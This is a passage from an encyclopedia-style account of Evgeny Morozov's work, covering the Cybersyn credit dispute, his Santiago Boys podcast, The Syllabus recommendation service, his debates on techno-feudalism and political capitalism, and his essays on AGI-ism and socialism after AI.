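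Janet Browne, who chaired Morozov's department at Harvard, defended him while praising Medina's book. She said that nobody had found evidence of plagiarism and that it was normal for "highbrow journalism" to have few citations. She also confirmed that several pages of the article, including comments on Medina's book, had been cut "for space reasons". In a second post, *@EvgenyMorozov @NewYorker #ShowUsTheMissingPages*, Vinsel (2014) asked to see the missing pages and said that lack of space was no excuse.

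Browne was loyal to a student and Ensmenger to a colleague, but they hardly disagreed about the facts. Morozov may well have done all the archival work he described, but that doesn't answer the complaint, because a writer who follows a historian to her sources owes her credit for finding them. The missing pages count somewhat in his favour, since they suggest that he had written more about the book than readers saw, though he let the shorter version run under his name. The complaint that he gave too little credit was fair, though the charge of copying remained unproven.

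### *The Santiago Boys*

Nine years later Morozov returned to the subject of Chile with much more material, in a podcast called The Santiago Boys. According to its website, the nine episodes took two years and more than 200 interviews, and the site was to carry transcripts and historical documents. The title refers to the young engineers around Allende and plays on the "Chicago Boys", the free-market economists who advised Augusto Pinochet, the general who took power in the coup. Morozov thinks historians have paid the economists too much attention and the engineers too little.

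The interviews explain choices that a technical description would leave out. Gui Bonsiepe, who led the design of the operations room, told Morozov that Beer wanted something like a club, with swivelling seats and no tables. A table has a head, where the most important person sits, and Beer wanted people to meet face to face as equals.

The podcast covers the technology of Allende's enemies as well as Cybersyn. A media sheet for The Santiago Boys uses the term "Dark Tech" for the tools of surveillance, propaganda and control that they used to bring him down. The main corporate opponent is ITT, an American telecommunications multinational. Morozov draws on the dependency theory of the 1970s, which held that poor countries stay poor partly because they rely on rich ones for capital and technology. He concludes that a government can't control its economy if foreign companies control the technology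 the economy runs on. *Why Chile's Santiago Boys launched Project Cybersyn* (Higgins, 2023) reports that Morozov sees lessons here for governments deciding how to regulate and use AI.

Cybersyn is good evidence of the problem of technological dependence, because it relied on a British theorist, London programmers and telex machines that happened to be in a warehouse. Chile had started to pursue technological independence, but the coup came before anyone could tell whether the plan would work, so the project is poor evidence for a solution.

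Most of the published praise comes from the podcast's website, which quotes only favourable reviews. The Financial Times called it "complex but rewarding", and the Los Angeles Times "surprisingly riveting". Doug Belshaw had found *To Save Everything, Click Here* frustrating and its manner annoying, but in *Dark Tech and Project Cybersyn* he thought Morozov's discussion of dark tech in an interview about the podcast was useful.

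Casas (2026), in *Reseña/Review (Morozov, Evgeny, “Los Santiago Boys”)*, reviewed the Spanish book version in an academic journal. He strongly recommended it and admired its combination of political thriller and documented research. He also noted that Beer comes across as something of a solutionist, who called the computer a "liberty machine" and credited the operations room with almost magical powers to change society. Morozov evidently applied to his hero the same criticism he had once aimed at Silicon Valley.

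The argument about credit resumed in June 2026, when the media theorist Geert Lovink praised the podcast on the mailing list nettime. Ted Byfield (2026), in *Interview with German Media Theorist Anna-Verena Nosthoff on Cybernetics and Criticism*, replied that the podcast had been a chance to put things right, but that in ten hours of audio Morozov had never named Medina, "unless I missed something". José-Carlos Mariátegui, who has written on Beer's work in Latin America, defended it as the product of years of original research. He added that neither Morozov nor Medina had been first. The Chileans Enrique Rivera and Catalina Ossa were interviewing participants and reconstructing a chair from the operations room by 2007. Byfield then agreed that Morozov had contributed serious research, but said he couldn't find the bibliography or transcripts. Mariátegui said the website was under maintenance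 at the time. Without those documents, outsiders can't easily judge how much of the podcast is new.

### The Syllabus

Morozov's other large project began as a research tool. As a doctoral student, he wanted to know which of the ten million books in Harvard's library he should read. He imagined the index of the book he had not yet written, with its people, concepts and institutions, and looked for a way to measure how closely other books matched it. He and some developers built a rough system that worked. After moving to Barcelona, he made 12 trips back to Massachusetts and scanned more than 10,000 books in hotel rooms.

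In September 2019 Morozov turned the system into The Syllabus, a service that recommends articles, books, podcasts and videos. He wanted to show that it could find good material without relying on popularity. In his view, companies funded by advertising reward whatever attracts clicks, and serious research goes unseen.

The Correspondent describes how The Syllabus worked at its launch. The team divided its interests into 60 themes and made a list of words, names and institutions for each, some with 1,000 entries. For example, to make the list for climate change, they would choose 40 important books and articles, have software extract the most common terms, and then correct the list by hand. The software compared each new item with the lists and scored it on every theme. An article on architecture and neoliberalism would score high on those two themes and low on most others.

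A second system followed sources that had already proved useful. If it found a good article, it added the author and publisher to the list. If dozens of people shared the article on Twitter, it also looked at what else they had shared. The service used sharing to discover material, not to rank it by popularity.

Human editors read, watched or listened to what the software had found, assessed it several times and picked the best of each week. During the launch Ekaitz Cancela, one of the editors, spent hours a day on podcasts while Morozov reviewed academic papers. The Syllabus' *What We Do* calls this combination of software and human editors "artisanal automation". Guest editors, including Brian Eno and the architect Rem Koolhaas, have also made selections.

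Morozov and Edward Tomordy, a friend who had left a partnership in a New York hedge fund, paid for the launch. The publisher is now a Dutch non-profit foundation, the Center for the Advancement of Infrastructural Imagination. The Syllabus' *Transparency* lists Morozov as one of its executive directors. The money comes from subscriptions at €12 a month, donations, and research commissioned by think tanks, companies and other institutions. In The Syllabus' *Our parent foundation*, the foundation says it runs "on a shoestring". The archive held more than 160,000 items after a little over four years, according to The Syllabus' *The good content is already here; it’s just not evenly distributed*. The Syllabus was still offering subscriptions in June 2026.

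It is fair to ask whether Morozov, the best-known critic of solutionism, had built a solution of his own with The Syllabus. Maurits Martijn, a reporter for The Correspondent, came close to asking this when he told Morozov that his enthusiasm for "optimisation" sounded like Silicon Valley. Morozov replied that he had spent weeks at the beach that summer, but that when he works he wants to "maximise everything". His reply was about how he spends his time and did not address the objection to the service.

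Morozov's stated aims for the project are a better defence, because he did not claim that it would fix the internet. He saw the problem as political as well as technical, and the causes he named included advertising and academic publishers who charge for taxpayer-funded research. He also told Martijn that he was not trying to build an alternative to the market economy. He hoped that people who saw what their taxes had paid for might demand free access to it, though a reading list can do little to change publishers.

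The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. Morozov refused to tell Martijn exactly how the software compares its lists with new material, calling this "our cutting-edge innovation". Masters of Media's *Is Evgeny Morozov’s The Syllabus the real Google antidote?* (2020) reviewed the service favorably but objected that users can't tell how the algorithm shapes what they see. The Syllabus advertises itself as an alternative to Big Tech's "opaque" algorithms, and Morozov had argued in his second book that auditors should inspect companies' secret algorithms. Although human editors can reject bad recommendations, they can't recover good articles that the software never shows them.

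### The books he announced

When Martijn visited in 2019, Morozov had not finished the history of the internet that led to these projects, and he expected it to fill three volumes. The Syllabus covered largely the same themes. In 2024 the website of A Sense of Rebellion described him as the author of his 2011 and 2013 books, but didn't mention the history or *Freedom as a Service*, another book he had announced. Author biographies are selective, so the omissions are weak evidence about the state of either book.

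The podcast on Brodey covers cybernetics, psychiatry, LSD and the counterculture, all subjects Morozov researched for the history. In 2025, Verso Libros published *Los Santiago Boys*, a 230-page book based on the nine episodes of his podcast on Chile, in Cancela's Spanish translation.

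## Essays on digital capitalism and artificial intelligence

### Landlords or capitalists?

In 2015 Morozov complained that critics of technology avoided discussing the market. Writers on the left soon wrote a lot about how technology firms make their money, but he disliked their most popular theory. The techno-feudal thesis holds that large technology firms live by extracting rent, as feudal lords did, and that capitalism is therefore giving way to something else. Capitalists have to invest and cut costs or lose to competitors who do, whereas feudal lords mostly left peasants to farm as they liked and took part of what they produced under threat of violence. The French economist Cédric Durand made the most sustained economic case for the comparison in his book *Techno-féodalisme* (2020). He argues that people can't easily leave the platforms that hold their data, which lets the platforms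 collect income without having to produce much.

Morozov's *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, published in New Left Review in early 2022, replies that these firms do produce something. He compares Google with Spotify. Both give users a product, either search results or a personalised stream of music, and sell advertisers access to the people who use it for free. Spotify has to license its music, which cost it $10 billion between 2006 and 2018, and it lost $810 million in 2020. Google pays nothing comparable for the web pages it indexes, and its parent company, Alphabet, earned $41 billion that year. Morozov accepts that personal data make the advertisements more valuable, but he thinks Google's free use of those pages explains far more of the profit.

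He also asks why technology companies would spend so much if they were landlords collecting rent. Alphabet's research and development budget rose from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion on research and development that year and employed one in every 153 working Americans. Some theorists treat a firm's income as rent if the firm employs hardly anyone to earn it. Morozov replies that an automated car wash has no staff but is still an ordinary business. Marx wrote that a capitalist with no workers would still make a profit, drawn from labour elsewhere in the economy.

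The spending figures refute the idea that technology firms are idle landlords. The argument about the index is harder for Morozov to answer, because a company that profits from other people's pages without paying for them does resemble a lord taking a share of the harvest. He replies that capitalism has always used force and politics to get cheap resources, from colonial plunder to slave labour, so more of the same is no sign that it is ending. This is consistent, but if capitalism includes everything that capitalists have ever done to get rich, it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that a technology firm was no longer capitalist.

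Durand (2022), in *Scouting Capital's Frontiers*, accepted that the firms invest but disputed the purpose of the investment. He used the medievalist Guy Bois's definition of feudalism as small individual production combined with a levy that lords enforced by political means. The first part doesn't fit the internet, which makes people more dependent on one another's work, but Durand thinks the second part does. A platform offers free access to attract users, the service improves as more people join, and smaller rivals can't catch up. The platform then collects something closer to a road toll than to a price. Durand added that investment had fallen as a share of national income across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over the past half-century.

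These figures describe whole economies, whereas Morozov's describe two or three firms, so both can be right. Durand admitted that the question "remains empirically uncertain" and that adequate statistics did not yet exist. He proposed that the system will have changed once appropriation exceeds capitalist exploitation, but nobody can apply that test without a way to measure the two. Morozov attacked the concept again in Le Monde diplomatique in August 2025. The two men then debated with Susan Watkins, the editor of New Left Review, in Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025), and Durand (2025) answered Morozov's article that December in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*

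### Max Weber in Silicon Valley

Morozov's other objection to the thesis, reflected in the title of that debate, was that the feudal metaphor implies a weak state, because feudal power was divided among many lords. The United States is not a weak state, and in the 2022 essay he pointed out that Google's former chief executive had led a Pentagon advisory board and that Mark Zuckerberg had defended Facebook by warning that breaking it up would help China.

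*Max Weber in Silicon Valley?*, by Morozov (2026), makes this its main subject. The Ideas Letter published the 406-page work on 3 December 2026. His opponents this time are the sociologist Dylan Riley and the historian Robert Brenner, who have argued since 2022 that the United States has moved into political capitalism, in which profits come mainly from political power over the state and less from productive investment. In their account, American capitalists once justified their wealth by the growth it brought, but after 1973 the world had too many factories and returns fell. Firms gradually found it more rewarding to get tax cuts, subsidies and cheap money from the state, and the two parties became rival coalitions competing for shares of wealth that neither could increase.

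Morozov objects that the US government now asks companies for something in return. The Pentagon lends money, buys stakes and guarantees prices, and the Commerce Department is choosing "national champions". The government wants chips, rare earths and tungsten. Japan and South Korea have also promised to invest up to $750 billion in American projects chosen by Donald Trump, and face higher tariffs if they decline. Making other states pay differs from the theory, in which capitalists make their own state pay.

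He thinks rivalry with China explains both developments. Since late 2025 the State Department has been assembling Pax Silica, an alliance to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a rival organisation. In 2022 Riley and Brenner had mentioned China only as a possible further reason for pandemic spending. In 2025 they wrote that geopolitical competition needed more theoretical work than they had room for.

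The historical half of Morozov's case is that capitalism was political from the start. The political writer John Ganz was among the first to describe this argument. In *Morozov on Politics and Capitalism; Iris Murdoch on Existentialism*, Ganz (2026) writes that Morozov treats techno-feudalism and political capitalism as closely related ideas because both overlook this history, in which the state was an active partner in production, technological development and sharing out the proceeds. Ganz cautioned that he had not finished reading, but the title of Morozov's conclusion, "Political Capitalism Is Capitalism Proper", supports his interpretation.

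Riley and Brenner could obviously reply that a company that now has a guaranteed price and a government loan is profiting from political power, whatever it produces. Morozov grants that the tax cuts have not gone away. Many of his examples are promises, so they are better evidence of what Washington wants than of what it will get. But Riley and Brenner's theory has trouble explaining why the government wants tungsten at all, while rivalry with China explains it easily. Ganz once doubted that any period of American capitalism was free of such arrangements, but later came round to much of Riley and Brenner's account. Even if the state was always involved, its involvement may have changed.

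### AGI-ism

Morozov's essays on AI begin from a similar suspicion that discussion of the technology overlooked the market. In May 2023, more than 350 executives and researchers signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Morozov replied the following month in The New York Times with "The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence". While the signatories worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, Morozov worried about what he called "AGI-ism", the belief that such a system is inevitable and, once made safe, good for everyone.

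Morozov considered AGI-ism an offshoot of neoliberalism, the doctrine that markets and private firms should run as much of life as possible, and thought they shared three biases. The first is that private companies do things better than public bodies. The second is that people should adapt to the world as they find it, for instance by using an app to cope with a problem a government could remove. The third is that efficiency matters more than other social aims. His example of the first was Uber, which offered cheap rides while investors covered its losses and presented itself to cities as a substitute for public transport. Prices rose when the investors wanted their money back, and he expected investors in AI companies to want the same.

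Morozov worried more about the ideology surrounding AGI than about rogue machines, because even an AGI that obeyed its owners perfectly would serve their need for profit. Making AGI safe would not remove that danger, and the harm was already visible without AGI. He argued that intelligence depends on institutions as well as brains, since it is easier to be clever on a fellowship at the Library of Congress than while working several jobs in a town without a bookshop. A society that put its hopes in AGI might neglect its schools and libraries and end up with less intelligence overall. He preferred a "Manhattan Project" for culture and education to the one proposed for AI safety.

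Some of the essay's doubts about technology have held up poorly. Morozov described self-driving cars as a pipe dream, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. He called AGI a daunting task that some people thought impossible, but by 2026 he was writing about agents that turn plain-language instructions into working code. His forecast about money has held up better. In "Max Weber in Silicon Valley?" he reports that nine firms spent $600 billion on AI in a year, while Goldman Sachs put the annual AI revenue needed to break even at about $300 billion. These figures show how much the companies need to earn, though they don't prove that prices will rise as Uber's did.

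The weakest step in the essay is treating two dangers as alternatives when both can occur at once. Whether people can keep control of a very capable system depends on how the system behaves, while whether a few companies become too powerful depends on who owns it. The two dangers may even make each other worse, because a firm under pressure to repay investors has a reason to cut short its safety tests. Morozov shows that solving the control problem would leave the political one in place, but an AGI that nobody could control would also remain dangerous under public ownership.

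### "The AI We Deserve"

The *Times* essay said little about what a better AI would look like. Morozov tried to answer that question in December 2024 in "The AI We Deserve", the lead essay of a forum in Boston Review. He asked what AI might have become without the Cold War. AI's military and corporate sponsors wanted machines that reach a given goal efficiently, and he thinks the field came to mistake that ability for intelligence in general.

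Morozov took an alternative from the engineer and novelist Hans Otto Storm, who contrasted making an object for a set purpose with picking up an oddly shaped stone and discovering what it might be good for. Archaeologists called such stones eoliths. Morozov thinks a good deal of everyday intelligence works like finding a use for the stone, with people discovering what they want as they go along. Software written to optimise a fixed goal can't help much with that.

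Morozov finds a distinction between augmenting people and enhancing them in the work of Warren Brodey and Avery Johnson, whose Boston laboratory was the subject of his podcast. A tool that augments performs a task and leaves its user unchanged, as when satellite navigation gets a driver home without teaching her the roads. A tool that enhances gives its user an ability or a sensitivity she didn't have before. Morozov called the intelligence that enhancing tools would cultivate "ecological" because it develops between people and their surroundings.

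The laboratory failed, so its history shows that some people in the 1960s wanted different machines, but not that they could have built them. Brian Eno, who had composed the podcast's music, said in his response that he had tried several programs that generate songs and pictures and found them both intriguing and boring. He suspected this was because much of the joy of art lies in making it. He also argued that companies driven by profit release products before anyone understands their social effects. The profit motive is also a problem for Morozov's proposal, because a tool that slowly makes its users more capable may be less profitable than one they can't do without, and someone would still have to pay for it.

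### "Socialism After AI"

Morozov next addressed who pays and who decides in *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter. Leonard Benardo, a senior vice-president of the Open Society Foundations, which were an early patron of Morozov, writes the publication's introductions. In the essay, Morozov accuses socialists of treating technology as neutral. He says they assume that a railway or a language model serves the wrong class under capitalism and would serve the right one after a change of ownership. He thinks language models show why this is wrong, because a new owner would inherit the choices already made in designing them. These include the decision to present a model as a partner in conversation, which encourages certain uses and attachments, and decisions about what it may politely say.

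Morozov's main target was Aaron Benanav, a Cornell scholar who has designed a socialist economy in some detail. Firms would compete in markets but could not keep their surpluses. Elected investment boards, representing workers, consumers, experts and the wider public, would decide which large projects to fund, weighing efficiency against care, free time and the environment. A separate "Free Sector" would support artists and political movements in developing new values.

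Morozov argued that people work out their values while using a technology, not beforehand. Nobody voted to make chatbots part of daily life, and people are deciding what they think about machine-written prose or artificial companions as they use them. A board that set standards of fairness in advance might produce a balanced and inoffensive AI that still felt as if strangers had designed it. He wanted cities, cooperatives and movements to run many AI projects, and to change or abandon them as they learned. He called this "worldmaking", by which he meant creating new abilities and aims instead of choosing among existing ones.

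In *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in The Ideas Letter, Benanav replied that his boards allow for values to change. Having a child or moving to another country also changes what a person values, he argued, and nobody concludes that such decisions are impossible to discuss. The boards would choose between rival projects, see what happened and revise their priorities. Small experiments would not need their permission, so a school could try existing AI tools with its own budget. But if a district wanted its own system at a cost of 20 to 30 million points, and the education sector had 100 million to invest that year, other projects would have to wait. Benanav said Morozov had no account of who would make such choices.

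Benanav also doubted the technology, writing that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out complex tasks by themselves, "remain undelivered". This was already wrong, and in his rejoinder Morozov described people building projects with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes working programs. The error barely weakens Benanav's main point, because more capable AI would compete even more with the green transition for money and electricity.

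In his long and often very rude rejoinder, *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov complains that he was misread, and he is partly right. His first essay called for institutions to support local experiments "at scale, with real resources", so he had not set them against collective control. He had also credited Benanav with saying that values evolve, but denied that Benanav had explained how production changes them. In Benanav's design, Morozov says, values arise mostly in the Free Sector and travel from there to the boards and the firms, and "the pipeline has no return valve". Yet Morozov quotes a passage in which Benanav says that the accumulation of decisions redefines values. So Benanav had claimed that production changes values, and the two still disagree about whether he explained how.

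Morozov then asked why anyone would want this kind of socialism, which he regards as the real issue. In the 1930s economists argued over whether planners could allocate resources as well as markets. He thinks the cleverer defenders of the market have stopped arguing on those terms. He cites a 1991 article in which James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg described the market as a creative process whose results can't be measured against any outside goal. On this view, people use the market to discover what they want and who they might become. Morozov thinks AI makes that promise feel real, because someone with an idea can quickly turn it into something that works. He expects that most people would rather colonise Mars than hold meetings about which lights to switch off.

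Morozov says he once believed the left could win the old debate with better planning tools, but had given up the idea by 2020. He says he later solved many of the technical puzzles and found that the solutions mattered less than he had hoped. He now considers designing such mechanisms "mostly a fool's errand".

The cities and cooperatives in Morozov's own proposal would still need computers, electricity and staff, and his rejoinder doesn't answer Benanav's question about who gets them, though he may be right that no one will fight for an investment board. He had faulted other critics in 2015 for lacking a political programme, but in 2026 he declined to provide one himself, arguing that socialists must first work out what human action and freedom are.

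### From a parking fine to the London School of Economics

On 17 September 2026 the Swedish newspaper Flamman published Morozov's next essay, *Så kan AI bli en kraft för frigörelse* ("How AI can become a force for liberation"). It starts with the story of Loren Cole, a 37-year-old cook in Lancashire whom a parking company fined £60 in July 2024. Cole contested the charge with the help of ChatGPT, won in court, billed the company for his time and came away with £462. Morozov warns the left against dismissing this, though he doesn't call it revolutionary politics. If people can fight small injustices with AI, he argues, they may wonder why they need the left.

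Morozov distinguishes two kinds of politics. The politics of distribution is about who gets what, including wages, hours and bargaining. The politics of inheritance concerns what people are able to become. Skills outlive the people who put them into tools, words and machines, so who inherits them is a political question. Morozov draws on Marx's idea that workers put their abilities into the things they make and then meet them again as an alien power. Under Frederick Taylor's factory system, managers timed skilled workers and gave their knowledge back to them as instruction cards. With AI, people get back the abilities themselves, such as advice and judgement, for a monthly fee.

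Morozov says Cole's success almost certainly became training material, so the model inherits his ingenuity while his neighbours have to start again from nothing. He offers no evidence about what happened to Cole's conversations, but his larger point doesn't depend on it, because these models did learn from an enormous amount of other people's writing and the companies charge for access to the result. He proposes that the left bring this inheritance under common ownership, following the example of the Swedish trade unions.

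He took the argument to the London School of Economics on 5 October 2026, at an event with the political theorist Lea Ypi. STICERD's announcement, *Socialism after AI* (2026), described a lecture on the lack of a good theory of how people act through technology, which he considers the blind spot of socialist thought. It also connected Europe's search for its own AI with the long technological dependence of poorer countries, the problem he had studied in Allende's Chile. Morozov's question was who controls the systems through which societies "learn, create, remember, govern and make worlds".
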